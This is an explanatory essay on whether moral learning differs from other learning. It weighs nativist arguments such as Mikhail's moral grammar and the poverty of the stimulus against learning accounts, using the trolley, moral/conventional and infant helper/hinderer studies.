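# Is Moral Learning Special? Whether Morality Can Be Learned Like Other Patterns, and What That Says About Human Moral Competence

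## What would make moral learning special?

Moral learning means acquiring moral norms, values and judgement through experience. People learn to tell right from wrong with fairly little explicit teaching, much as they learn to speak. Much of the debate about moral learning is over whether both involve the same kind of learning.

A three-year-old may know what the word "dog" means and also that it is wrong to take another child's toy. She learned both from a limited number of messy examples. Adults pointed at a spaniel, a cartoon poodle and a muddy terrier across the road, and said "dog". When she grabbed a truck from another child, the child howled and someone told her that it wasn't nice. She can now apply what she learned to new cases, calling an unfamiliar breed a dog and objecting when somebody takes a stranger's bucket at the beach.

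Young children's moral judgments are already quite sophisticated. *Moral Development* (Dahl and Srinivasan, 2026) reports that by their third birthday, children often protest when one puppet destroys another's property. Three- and four-year-olds typically say that hitting would be wrong in a place with no rule against it, even if the adults there had given permission. So children of this age can tell acts that are wrong in themselves from acts that are wrong only because a rule or an authority forbids them. This is called the moral/conventional distinction, and drawing it takes more than memorising what gets them told off.

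Learning that grabbing is wrong seems to differ from learning what a dog is in three ways. First, a child can see a dog, but cannot see the wrongness of grabbing in the way that she can see the grabbing. Second, if every English speaker began to use "dog" for foxes too, the word would cover foxes, but agreement does not seem to settle what is wrong in the same way. Societies that now prohibit slavery once accepted it, and few people want to say that slavery was fine until opinion changed. Third, a child can know what a dog is and have no feelings about dogs, but a child who knows that grabbing is wrong and does not care at all seems to have missed part of the lesson.

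Cultural variation does little to set moral learning apart from other kinds of learning. Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2017) note that some societies treat giving a job to a relative as corruption, while others treat it as an obligation. Nichols (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Moral Learning*, gives the example of the Mbuti, who think it wrong to steal from each other but acceptable to steal from outsiders. But words vary from place to place even more than morals do, and nobody concludes that children don't learn words. If anything, the variation shows that children must learn a good deal about morality, because each child has to pick up the local version.

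### What the child acquires, and how

A child might hand back a toy because the other child is upset, or because the teacher is watching. Her moral performance, the judgement or action she produces, is the same either way. Moral competence is the ability to reach morally appropriate judgements and actions for morally relevant reasons, in new cases as well as familiar ones. The distinction comes from linguistics, and Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, lists it among the concepts his research programme takes from Noam Chomsky. A parrot can produce a flawless sentence without being competent in the language, while a fluent speaker may stammer despite being competent. Similarly, a child who snatches a toy and hides it behind her back may know exactly what she has done wrong.

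AI researchers have adopted the distinction between performance and competence because a machine's answers are easier to collect than its reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) describes performance as producing acceptable outputs and competence as being able to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. Researchers agree less about how much competence has to include. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) splits it into five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, stating the moral reasons those features provide, combining them into a coherent judgement, and noticing when more information is needed.

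Libert and his co-authors test for something less demanding, which they can judge from behaviour alone. They check, for example, whether a system's verdict stays the same when only the wording of a case changes, and whether it changes in an orderly way as the stakes rise. They accept that an agent with stable but bad values could do well on much of this, and they call their conditions a floor.

The other pair of terms describes the processes involved in learning. Domain-general learning uses processes that also serve other subjects, such as language, causes or space, while a domain-specific process serves only one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes a well-known argument for a domain-specific process, from Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. People make predictable mistakes when they look for violations of an abstract rule linking numbers and colours,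 but make fewer when the rule sets a minimum age for drinking alcohol. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that moral judgement evolved as a specialised capacity. According to the encyclopedia, morality must have an innate core if they are right.

The evolutionary conclusion does not follow from specialisation alone, because a process can be domain-specific without being inborn. Literate adults, for example, have highly specialised skills for recognising print that nobody is born with. In *Is Morality a Gadget?*, Heyes (2019) argues that even language and the reading of other people's minds are specialised devices that children build through social interaction.

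A few kinds of learning come up often. In learning from labelled examples, someone supplies cases together with the right answers, and the learner adjusts until her own answers match. An adult who points and says "dog" or says "that was mean" is supplying a label. In learning from reward (reinforcement learning), nobody supplies the answer. The learner acts, and she becomes more inclined to do the same again if things turn out better than she expected, and less inclined if they turn out worse. A simple learner of this kind forms habits, while a more elaborate one learns what leads to what and can use that to plan.

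Bayesian learning starts from several possible explanations, each held with some degree of confidence. New evidence shifts confidence towards the explanations that made that evidence more likely. Suppose a child hears "dog" three times, each time for a dalmatian. If the word covered all dogs, three dalmatians in a row would be an odd coincidence, so she has some reason to suspect that it means only dalmatians. Psychologists call this the size principle, by which a narrower category becomes more likely when every example fits it. In a talk abstract, *Rational learners and moral rules*, Nichols (2015) argued that the same principle can explain how children interpret moral rules from scant and equivocal evidence.

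A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a neural network trained to predict text. The training program gives the network a passage, has it compute how likely each possible next piece of text is, and compares the result with the actual next piece. The program then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network so that it gives the actual next piece a higher probability. Repeated over an enormous amount of text, this amounts to learning from labelled examples in which the text supplies the labels. Developers usually then train the model further on example answers to instructions and on human ratings, which serve as a reward. Libert and colleagues note that refusing dangerous requests has become one of the primary objectives of work on this later stage.

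Infants also learn some things by prediction. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, cites experiments in which eight-month-olds, without any labels, picked out the words in fluent speech by tracking which sounds tend to follow which.

Heyes adds a distinction that applies to all of these, between learning *about* others and learning *from* them. A child learns about others when she watches people's faces after a toy changes hands and works out for herself that snatching upsets people. She learns from others when she adopts an adult's disapproval, because she acquires some of what the adult knows. This can happen without instruction, through the adult's sharp tone or choice of words. The two kinds of learning are hard for an observer to tell apart, but they imply very different origins for a child's morality.

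### Four claims under one word

Someone who says that moral learning is special may mean any of the following.

1. It needs inborn moral knowledge. General learning abilities plus an ordinary childhood would not be enough, so some moral content, or a mental system dedicated to morality, must be there from the start. This is moral nativism.
2. Its subject matter has no learnable pattern. Right and wrong depend on the details of each case in such a way that past cases do not prepare a learner for the next one.
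3. Nothing independent corrects the learner. There is no ground truth, meaning no set of correct answers against which to check hers, only the opinions of other people.
4. The learner must come to care as well as to know. Somebody could get every answer right and still lack what moral learning is supposed to produce.

Even the most general learning process depends on unlearned starting dispositions, as Railton says. Nativists make the further claim that some of what is inborn is specifically moral.

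A person can accept one of these claims without the others, though people often run them together. Mikhail, a nativist, thinks that two unspoken rules can explain a very large class of judgements about trolley problems (dilemmas in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes at the cost of another life). One rule prohibits intentional battery. The other is the principle of double effect, which roughly allows some harms that a person foresees but does not intend. These rules form a clear pattern, so he accepts nativism while firmly denying that morality is patternless. A mind could also apply both rules without caring about anyone on the tracks.

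A subject can have correct answers that anyone can check and still have no pattern to learn. In a fair lottery, anyone can look up the result of each draw the next morning, but studying a thousand past draws does not help predict the next one. Morality would be like this if each situation had its own right answer and the answers had nothing in common. The closest philosophical view is particularism, which holds that moral judgement does not depend on general moral principles. Many particularists would reject the lottery comparison, however, since a person can do without principles and still think that experience improves moral judgement.

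Dress codes show the reverse. A newcomer to an office learns the pattern within a week, without inborn knowledge of it, yet correct dress is only what people there accept. One could think that morals are also fully learnable and depend only on what the group accepts. One could also reject all three of these claims and insist only on caring. On that view, moral rules are learnable, patterned and true, but a person who knows them all and is unmoved by them has not finished learning. Dahl and Srinivasan hold that morality requires a capacity to care about, understand and connect with others. This would bring back nativism only if the caring were inborn and also counted as knowledge, and a baby's distress at another baby's crying is not obviously moral knowledge.

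Separating the claims matters because different evidence bears on each. An experiment with six-month-olds can provide evidence for or against inborn moral knowledge, but almost no evidence about whether moral questions have correct answers. A computer model that predicts people's verdicts on unfamiliar cases would be good evidence that the verdicts follow a pattern, but it wouldn't show whether the verdicts were right or whether anything in the machine cared about them.

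### Success without a theory of morality

Moral learning is awkward to study scientifically because "learning" is, as Railton puts it, a success term. A person who ends up with a false belief about Paris has not learned something about Paris. Moral learning would then seem to need a standard of moral success, and philosophers have not agreed on one in over two thousand years.

Railton gets round this by setting the contested theories aside and identifying six features that moral judgement has on nearly all of them. The toy example can illustrate each one. The judgement is impartial, so snatching is no better when the child does it herself. It is general, covering buckets as well as trucks. It is consistent, giving like cases like verdicts. It is independent of special authority, so the teacher's permission would not make the snatching all right. It guides thought and action, making some difference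 to what she does. And it is concerned with harm and benefit, so the other child's distress counts in its own right, not just because it brings a scolding.

Scientific inquiry shares the first five features. A physicist's result should not depend on who she is or which professor endorses it, it should hold in other laboratories, and it should change what people believe and do. But she cannot reject a hypothesis because its truth would be terrible for someone, whereas harm to someone is often the main consideration in a moral judgement. Railton claims that harm and benefit bear on moral judgement in every major tradition, including those built on duties or virtues. He does not claim, as some utilitarians do, that they are all there is to morality.

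Researchers can ask whether a child or a machine comes to judge in ways that have these six features without deciding whether utilitarians or their opponents are right. The list is not perfectly neutral, though. A duty to favour one's own relatives can pass as impartial if everyone has the same duty towards theirs. It is harder to count the Mbuti rule about outsiders as impartial, unless the Mbuti would grant outsiders the same licence to steal from them. Dahl and Srinivasan also note that, on most theories, people judge partly by concerns with authority, loyalty or purity, whether or not the theorist calls those concerns moral. A rule that rests only on a leader's command would fail Railton's test of independence, even if its followers held it sacred.

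In his encyclopedia entry, Nichols defines moral learning more loosely than Railton does, as the acquisition of norms and values in the moral domain. By that definition, a Mbuti child who picks up the local rule about theft has learned something moral. Nichols's definition suits the study of how people acquire norms, while Railton's suits the study of how they get beyond the norms they were given. Neither closes the gap between "is" and "ought", because explaining how a child acquired a norm does not by itself show that the norm is good.

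### Hume's parallel

The idea that moral learning might be ordinary learning is much older than the current research. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, which Railton dates to 1738, David Hume asked how people get from what they sense to what they believe. They sense particular, passing events, but their beliefs are general and extend to times and places that nobody has observed. A child who sees a cup fall off a table and break several times comes to believe that dropping cups breaks them. She never saw the causation itself, and no number of broken cups logically guarantees that the next one will break. Moral beliefs also go beyond the evidence for them. When the child sees someone snatch a toy, she sees the snatching and the tears that follow, but not the wrongness.

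Earlier philosophers had often filled this gap with innate ideas. On Railton's reading, Hume had two objections. First, an innate idea can be false. Second, even a true innate rule has to be applied. A child born knowing "do not harm" would still have to work out which of the events around her were harms, and which harms were accidents. Another innate rule about how to apply the first would not solve the problem, because it would also have to be applied.

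Hume's answer was that the mind by default projects the patterns it has met onto new cases, and experience then tests the result. A belief that keeps failing gets, in his phrase, "broke into pieces". Sympathy supplies much of the material for moral beliefs, because it gives a person some experience of what things are like for someone else. This more hopeful version of Hume is partly Railton's, since many readers take Hume to be a thoroughgoing sceptic about all such beliefs. Railton sees its modern descendants in reinforcement learning and Bayesian learning, both of which use expectations that experience then corrects.

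The parallel with causal learning weakens a common argument that moral beliefs must have a special source because they go beyond the evidence. Causal beliefs also go beyond the evidence, and people still acquire them. This doesn't refute nativism, because a nativist can reply that the gap is much wider in the moral case. Whether it is depends on how much evidence children actually get. The parallel is also weakest when it comes to correcting mistakes. A child who expects a cup to bounce can drop it and see whether it does. If she believes it is fine to take toys from children she doesn't like, it is much less clear what would change her mind. The other child's tears might, but only if she already thinks they matter.

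### A late start as a research field

For most of the twentieth century, researchers studied moral learning under other names. Railton searched Google's digitised books for "moral development" and found that use of the phrase grew dramatically between 1960 and 1980, then slowly declined. "Social learning" followed much the same pattern, but he found no results for "moral learning".

The turning point was a 2017 special issue of the journal *Cognition*. In its introduction, *Moral Learning*, Cushman, Kumar and Railton (2017) wrote that fifteen years of research on how moral judgement works had overshadowed the question of how people learn it. They said that a new body of work on moral learning had become established, drawing on formal methods from other fields, including Bayesian inference and reinforcement learning. They also reported that social learning and decision-making, especially in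 moral matters, sometimes involve specialised cognitive systems. In his own article in the issue, however, Railton argues that moral understanding comes from domain-general learning and requires no innate moral faculty.

Two years later Heyes described research on moral learning as the study of what domain-general processes contribute to moral beliefs and values. She welcomed this research but complained that moral psychology as a whole still leaned towards nativism, particularly by treating anything that appears early in infancy as inborn. She also criticised the field's methods, and this criticism applies to moral learning research as much as to its rivals. Models and laboratory experiments can show how children could learn morality, but researchers have to observe what happens to children in everyday life to find out how they actually learn it.

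## Are children born with moral knowledge?

The nativism that Heyes complains about is fairly new. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1861 that moral feelings are acquired, not innate. Heyes cites the nativist philosopher Richard Joyce, who observed that people rarely challenged Mill on this until Cosmides and Tooby published their work on detecting cheats in 1992. Nativists have since differed widely on what is inborn. Some propose particular rules, such as a ban on sex between siblings. Others propose broad categories of concern, such as care and fairness, or a disposition to separate moral rules from conventional ones. The most detailed proposal takes its model from linguistics.

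### Morality as a grammar

Native speakers of English say "in March", "on Monday" and "at noon". They notice at once when a foreigner gets one of these wrong, but few could state the rule. John Rawls thought a sense of justice might be similar. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he compared describing it to describing a speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical. The principles that would reproduce a person's judgements might go well beyond anything she could put into words.

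Rawls's point was about how to describe moral judgement, and it doesn't imply that anyone is born with the principles. Chomsky had argued that part of grammar is present at birth, in a form common to all human languages, because children end up knowing more about sentence structure than they could have learned from the sentences they hear. Susan Dwyer extended the claim to morality in the 1990s, and Marc Hauser brought it to a wide audience in *Moral Minds* (2006). Mikhail worked out the rules in the most detail, in a programme he calls universal moral grammar.

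The comparison with language is attractive because it might explain why morals are found everywhere yet differ from place to place. Incest rules vary in this way. Nichols notes that parts of Korea forbid marriage between first cousins, while Saudi Arabia permits it. In parts of south India, a person may marry the child of a parent's opposite-sex sibling but not the child of a same-sex sibling. A nativist can say that the prohibition itself is inborn and that each culture sets who counts as too close, much as each language sets whether the verb comes before or after its object. But this explanation would fit nearly any variation unless someone lists the possible settings in advance. Linguists have tried to draw up such lists, while moral nativists have produced little that compares.

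### Deriving the trolley verdicts

Mikhail's best evidence that unspoken moral rules exist comes from a pair of trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the first, a bystander can switch the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, she is standing on a footbridge next to a large man and can save the five only by pushing him into the trolley's path, where his body will stop it. In a study published in 2007, Hauser, Mikhail and three colleagues put versions of these cases to several thousand people over the internet. About 85% said that diverting the trolley was permissible, and about 12% said the same of pushing the man. Both actions kill one person to save five, so people were not judging by the number of deaths alone. Most of those who judged the two cases differently could not give a reason that accounted for the difference.

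In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail proposes that the mind first converts the story into a structural description of the act, and then applies moral rules to that description. The conversion has several steps. The mind puts the events in order of time and cause. It marks some effects as good and others as bad. It then works out what the agent is trying to do, which the story doesn't state. Here Mikhail assumes a default: unless there is evidence otherwise, people take an agent to be pursuing the good effects and not the bad ones. So the bystander's goal is to save the five. Every event on the causal path from her action to that goal counts as a means, and anything else that she causes counts as a side effect. The two acts come out like this:

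- **Switch:** she pulls the switch → the trolley turns → the five survive. On a separate branch, the trolley turns → it hits the man on the side track.
- **Footbridge:** she pushes the man → the trolley hits him → the trolley stops → the five survive.

The last step is to find any event of a prohibited type. Battery, in the legal sense, is harmful contact without consent, and both stories contain it. On the footbridge, the battery is on the path to the goal, so the agent intends it as a means, and the rule against intentional battery forbids the act. At the switch, the battery is on the side branch. The agent knows it will happen, but her plan does not need it, since the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty.

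The principle of double effect then permits her to do something otherwise forbidden if four conditions hold: she does not intend the bad thing itself, she does intend the good effect, the good outweighs the bad, and no better option is available. Throwing the switch meets all four conditions, but the act in the footbridge case fails the first, so it is forbidden even though it would save five people and kill one.

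People might simply recoil from shoving somebody to his death, so the researchers also used a pair of cases in which nobody touches anybody. The side track now loops back to the main line, and turning the trolley would not save the five by itself. In one version, the body of a heavy man on the loop stops the trolley. In the other, a heavy object stops it, and the man happens to be standing in front of the object. The agent does the same thing in both, and only the structure differs. About 56% of participants judged turning the trolley permissible in the first version, and 72% did in the second.

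The difference is in the direction Mikhail's theory predicts, but it is 16 percentage points, compared with 73 for the original pair. A majority also permitted using a man's body to stop a trolley, which Mikhail's rules forbid. So the distinction between means and side effect seems to affect people's judgements, but something else must account for most of the gap between the switch and the footbridge. Physical contact is the obvious candidate, and Joshua Greene and other psychologists have argued for it.

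Even a perfect derivation would only describe the rules that adult verdicts follow. It would not show that children are born knowing them, because people also follow rules they have learned, as English speakers do with a rule about Mondays.

### The poverty of the moral stimulus

Nativists argue that unspoken moral rules are inborn because learners know more than their evidence could have taught them. This is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Stephen Butterfill's lecture notes *Origins of Moral Psychology* lay out its general form in six steps, following the linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz. Applied to Mikhail's principle, the steps are as follows.

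1. Children acquire the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect.
2. To learn it from data alone, they would need a particular kind of evidence, such as examples that separate the two kinds of harm, with somebody's verdict on each.
3. Children do not get that evidence.
4. So they do not learn the distinction from data alone.
5. All acquisition is either driven by data or primed by something innate.
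6. So something innate primes children to acquire the distinction.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise or show that the conclusion is weaker than it looks. In 2002, Pullum and Scholz looked for a well-supported argument of this kind in linguistics and reported finding none. Butterfill thinks one has since been found.

Mikhail (2008), in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, defends the moral version of the poverty of the stimulus argument against the philosopher Chandra Sripada. He accuses Sripada of reducing moral learning to simple commands like "share your toys", which children obviously could learn from their parents. According to Mikhail, even young children know something closer to a legal code, with abstract theories of crime, contract and agency. He argues that no known process of instruction, imitation or socialisation explains how they acquire this knowledge,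 which is a reason to conclude that it may be innate.

Mikhail's argument by elimination is weak because it rules out only the known accounts of learning. Each new account, including the statistical ones that Nichols and others have since developed, is another he has to rule out. It is also unclear whether young children know as much as his argument requires. He cites findings that three- and four-year-olds use an actor's purpose to distinguish two acts with the same result. But distinguishing a deliberate harm from an accident is much easier than distinguishing a harm that someone intends from one that she foresees and accepts.

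The philosopher Jesse Prinz disputes the third premise. He argues that children get a great deal of moral evidence, much of it emotional and hard to ignore. Parents scold, threaten, withdraw affection and point at the crying victim. Observers of families have also found that caregivers tend to respond to hitting by talking about the victim or asserting their power, but to bad manners by talking about rules and order. A child who notices this difference has evidence for sorting the offences into two kinds.

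Kim Sterelny, another philosopher, compares the child to an apprentice. An apprentice carpenter does not have to work out joinery from finished chairs alone, because the workshop also has half-finished pieces, suitable tools and people who react when he picks up the wrong one. Adults similarly surround children with stories about villains, games with rules, gossip and running commentary. People also discuss morality much more openly than grammar, since families argue about whether something was fair but hardly ever about where a pronoun may go.

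A nativist can accept all this and reply that it is the wrong sort of evidence, because adults can hardly teach the principle of double effect if, as the internet survey found, they cannot state it. But children can learn *from* others, in Heyes's sense, without a lesson. A parent who cannot state a moral rule may still "leak" it when angry, much as English-speaking parents pass on the phrase "on Monday" without being able to explain it.

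It is unclear whether parents' reactions give children the right information. Suppose a girl shoves past her brother to reach the biscuits, knowing that he will fall. On another day she shoves him over to make him drop his biscuit. The first harm is a side effect and the second is a means. If parents reliably get angrier about the second, then children have the evidence that they lack according to the third premise. If parents react the same way to both, that supports Mikhail's argument. Finding out would require observing many families at home and counting how parents react, and neither side in this exchange offered such a count.

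Sterelny also doubts that people need stored principles, since they might judge a new case by its likeness to familiar ones. But the two loop cases look nearly identical, and a person has to represent the difference between means and side effect to tell them apart. This supports nativism less than it seems to, because a child needs to represent goals, means and side effects to understand any action, whether it is wrong or not. She uses them, for example, to predict that a man fetching a ladder is about to climb something. So most of the machinery in Mikhail's derivation could belong to a general understanding of action. Only a couple of rules about harm would then be specifically moral, and those are much easier to learn once the rest is in place.

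### Hitting and pyjamas

Dwyer rested much of her case on a different accomplishment, children's ability to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Adults tell children not to hit and not to wear pyjamas to school, often in the same tone of voice, yet children treat the two rules very differently. This raises the question of where children get the distinction.

Elliot Turiel began the experiments on this question in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, he was arguing against Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, the leading theorists of moral development. Both held that young children see all rules alike, as imposed by adults. Kohlberg thought children between about two and a half and six regard wrong behaviour as more or less whatever gets punished.

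Turiel's test starts with a short story about a transgression that the child would recognise, such as one child pushing another off a swing. The experimenter asks whether the act was wrong, then asks whether it would still be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it, whether it would be wrong at a school in another country, and why it is wrong. The experimenter classes the child's judgement as moral if the child says the act is wrong whatever the authorities say and wherever it happens, and as conventional if the wrongness depends on the rule and the place.

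In 1981, Judith Smetana put questions like these to 44 preschool children, aged from about two and a half to nearly five. They rated acts such as hitting as more serious than breaches of preschool convention, and as less dependent on a rule. Many other experiments up to the mid-1980s gave similar results. Children said that unprovoked hitting, stealing and wrecking someone's property were wrong regardless of authority, and explained this by the harm done. They said that chewing gum in class or calling the teacher by her first name was wrong only if there was a rule against it, and their explanations mentioned order, authority or punishment. Most children drew the distinction by their fourth birthday, and some drew it much earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an overwhelming victory for Turiel over Piaget and Kohlberg.

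Turiel thought that children work out the distinction between moral and conventional rules from experience. Heyes lists this distinction among the things that people have proposed as inborn, but Turiel belongs to a tradition that contrasts its own view with nativism. When one child hits another, an onlooker can see the victim's pain, and the pain is there whatever the teacher has said. Nothing comparable happens when someone wears pyjamas to school, so that is wrong only because a rule forbids it. If Turiel is right, the events themselves provide the evidence that Dwyer thought was missing. The child still has to regard another person's pain as bad, and nativists can fairly ask where that comes from.

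A more basic problem is that the distinction may be less clean than the experiments make it look. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and three colleagues complained in 2007 that researchers had mostly tested it on schoolyard harms, so they gave adults less familiar ones. In one story, a ship's officer whips a sailor for being drunk on duty. Around half of the participants found this acceptable when the story was set three hundred years ago, but fewer than one in ten did when it was set in the present. In another, a sergeant physically abuses recruits as part of their training. Most participants accepted this if his superiors had authorised it, but few did if his superiors had forbidden it. Both acts are plainly harmful, but participants' judgements depended on the period and the orders, which Turiel's test treats as the mark of a convention.

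Defenders can reasonably reply, as the psychologist Paulo Sousa argued, that participants who accept the whipping may not see it as an unjust harm. Perhaps they imagine that an eighteenth-century officer had no other way to keep a ship safe. In that case they are applying the same moral rule to different circumstances, just as people who accept surgery still hold the rule against cutting people with knives. This reply preserves the distinction but complicates Turiel's simple story of how a child learns it, because if only *unjust* harms count, she can no longer tell that an act is wrong just from the victim's tears. It also doesn't answer the objection from Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt that people outside the West treat a much wider range of acts as moral matters than those involving harm, justice and rights.

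Kelly and Stich's participants were adults, so their results do not challenge the finding that preschoolers judge hitting differently from breaking a rule about pyjamas. The results matter more for the nativist claim that evolution supplied a distinct category of moral rules. If seriousness, independence of authority and generality do not always go together in adults' judgements, it is harder to say what that category is.

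### Helpers and hinderers

Four-year-olds have had time to learn, so nativists have looked for evidence in babies. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published the best-known experiment in *Nature* in 2007. Infants watched a red circle with googly eyes try to climb a hill and slide back. On its next try, either a second shape pushed it to the top from below or a third shape pushed it to the bottom from above. When an experimenter then offered the infants the two shapes that had pushed the circle, fourteen of the sixteen ten-month-olds and all twelve six-month-olds chose the helper. The preference disappeared when the shapes pushed an inanimate object without eyes.

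Hamlin and her colleagues later got similar results with other stories. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* describes one in which a puppet drops its ball, and one character returns the ball while another runs off with it. Five-month-olds reached for the character that returned the ball, and three-month-olds, who are too young to reach reliably, looked at that character longer. Perhaps most strikingly, eight-month-olds preferred a character that *hindered* a puppet which had itself behaved badly, a preference that a simple liking for helpful-looking movements would not obviously produce. By 2013 Hamlin was arguing that parts of human morality are innate, because these evaluations appear so early and do not seem to come from socialisation or specifically moral experience.

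Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, suggested that the babies might just like bouncing. In the original displays, the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, so the helper appeared with a fun event and the hinderer with a collision. When they moved the bounce, the infants tended to choose the character that appeared with it. Scarf and colleagues claimed that simple association could also account for the result with eight-month-olds, though they did not fully explain it.

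Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the climber's gaze mattered. In her own displays the climber looked towards the top of the hill, which shows that its goal is to get there. Scarf's climber had loose eyes that did not look towards the top. Hamlin tested bouncing against gaze in new experiments and concluded that gaze drove the infants' preferences. That answers the objection about bouncing, but it also means that the effect can disappear just because the climber's eyes are loose.

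Other laboratories have had mixed results. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two attempts to replicate another of Hamlin's studies, in which one puppet helps to open a box and another slams it shut. In the original, 75% of nine-month-olds picked the helper, but neither replication found a significant preference. Heyes cites a review that found the effect in only 37% of the experiments by researchers outside the original group. That is a poor record for such a famous result. If "found" means statistically significant, it is still well above chance, because a standard test would favour helpers by accident only about one time in forty. Unpublished failures and confounds like the bouncing could each explain some of the excess.

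Hamlin joined a large collaboration called ManyBabies 4 to repeat the hill experiment. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants, using the same videos. Of these infants, 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, supplied usable data. About 49% of the infants chose the helper. In a control condition with an inanimate object, about 56% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The researchers concluded that the true effect in this set-up is weaker than people had thought, appears later, or does not exist.

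Michael Frank, a psychologist who worked on the project, warns in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024) against reading this as proof that the original was wrong. He thinks bad measurement is unlikely, since the teams were careful and the sample could have detected a much smaller effect than the one from 2007. But the thousand babies all watched the same set of videos, and some people have suggested that the animations were too fast for infants to follow. Frank adds that in large replication projects the details of the procedure tend to affect results much more than the choice of participants does. So the original may have been a false positive, or babies may really prefer helpers and nobody knows how to elicit that preference reliably.

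Frank is right that both are possible, but the second does little to support nativism. Experts, including the original study's author, designed the videos and were trying to make the effect appear. If six-month-olds had an innate ability to evaluate how others behave, we would expect it to show up under more than a narrow range of conditions that specialists cannot specify.

### Five days old

The most recent evidence is from much younger babies. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (2025), Geraci, Surian, Hamlin and colleagues showed five-day-olds two looping videos side by side and timed how long they looked at each. The characters were faceless grey balls. In the first experiment, one ball approached another in one video and moved away from it in the other. The second experiment was a simplified version of the hill experiment, and the third repeated it with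 new babies and a preregistered plan. In the control conditions, the second ball never moved by itself, so adults saw only an object being pushed around. Each group had 18 newborns.

| Experiment | Videos | Looking time, social version | Looking time, control version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approach / avoidance | 44.5 s / 25.1 s | 30.6 s / 30.8 s |
| 2 | Helping / hindering | 45.6 s / 30.1 s | 31.6 s / 37.5 s |
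| 3 | Helping / hindering | 45.2 s / 28.2 s | Not run |

In all three experiments, 14 of the 18 babies in the social condition looked longer at the friendlier video, which is the smallest number out of 18 that reaches the usual threshold for significance. The comparisons of average looking time are more convincing. The third experiment has no control group because the first author moved to another university and lost access to newborns.

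Five-day-old babies have had very little time to learn what helping is, so this is the best evidence so far that some social preference does not depend on experience. Hamlin told UBC Psychology, in *Kindness counts*, that the babies were already picking up on friendly and unfriendly interactions. But looking at something doesn't mean approving of it, since people also stare at car crashes. The approach videos had as large an effect as the helping videos, even though the researchers describe approaching as clearly non-moral. And in the helping video, the second ball pushes the first in the direction it already seemed to be trying to go, so babies might just like things that move in harmony. Geraci and colleagues acknowledge this kind of explanation for the findings with older infants, and say it remains open whether infants' earliest responses are moral at all.

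### Early and universal do not mean inborn

Heyes regards the helper studies as an example of a wider bias. Five years passed before anyone pointed out the bouncing, and nearly ten before it became clear that other laboratories could not reliably repeat the result. By then, hundreds of papers had cited it. She thinks moral psychologists trusted the result because it suited them. Researchers have likewise seen one-year-olds help strangers and taken this as a sign of an inherited tendency, without asking where the children might have learned to help.

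Her other main example is contagious crying. Newborns cry when they hear another newborn cry, and many psychologists take this to be inborn empathy. Heyes infers from a 1971 experiment by Marvin Simner that infants instead learn the response, because they feel distressed while hearing themselves cry and come to associate the sound with the feeling. The newborns in that experiment cried more at recordings of their own crying than at another baby's, and less at the cries of a six-month-old. However, Geraci and colleagues cite experiments in which newborns were more distressed by another baby's crying than by their own, so the evidence is less one-sided than Heyes suggests. Heyes concedes that she could be accused of cherry-picking because she chose prominent examples, and invites nativists to offer the studies they consider strongest.

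Distress at another's distress is not unique to humans, either. Nichols describes a 1964 experiment in which monkeys could get food by pulling a chain that also gave another monkey an electric shock. Most of them went hungry for long periods instead of pulling it. Nobody thinks these monkeys grasp the principle of double effect, so whatever stopped them evidently doesn't require a moral code.

Finding a moral rule in every society doesn't show that it is innate, any more than finding it in young children does. Heyes separates three sources of what people know: nature, which works through genes; nurture, which is a person's own experience of the world; and culture, which is information inherited from other people. Her example of culture is the preparation of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. In West Africa, children learn from adults how to scrape, wash, ferment and boil it. A child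 who tried to discover the method alone would very probably poison herself first. Culture doesn't always make groups differ. If every society that failed to restrain violence among its own members fell apart or copied its neighbours, a ban on such violence could become universal without any gene for it. Heyes asks whether morality is a "gadget" in this sense, something that groups could improve over generations the way they improved their recipes.

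She acknowledges that she has not shown that it is one. After a year of reading the literature, she could not tell, partly because few researchers distinguish between what children work out about other people and what they adopt from them.

### What "inborn" could mean

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "inborn" for claims of very different strength. The strongest is that children are born with moral principles, such as double effect or a rule against battery. The evidence for this is poor. Adults' moral judgments follow Mikhail's rules only roughly, nobody has found the rules in infants, and the argument that children could not have learned them depends on an unchecked claim about the evidence children receive.

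A more modest claim is that children are born ready to learn moral rules, and that each culture supplies the rules. This would explain why children draw the moral/conventional distinction so early, and it fits the variation between cultures better. But Turiel and Prinz each explain the same facts differently, without assuming this readiness. Three-year-olds also protest when a puppet breaks the arbitrary rules of a game they have only just learned, so they may be ready to learn rules of any kind. A good test would be to teach children new moral and non-moral rules, with equally good evidence and equally strong reactions from adults, and see whether they learn the moral ones faster or apply them more widely. A clear advantage for the moral rules would support nativism.

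The most modest claim is that babies start out with general social preferences. They attend to faces and to living movement, react to crying, and look longer at some friendly interactions than at hostile ones. The evidence supports this claim, although the newborn experiments are small and other laboratories still need to repeat them. These preferences could matter a great deal for moral learning, because a child who finds other people's distress unpleasant has a reason to notice what causes it. But she needs more than these preferences to know that stealing is wrong, that a promise is binding, or whether she may divert a trolley.

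## Can general-purpose learning produce moral rules and intuitions?

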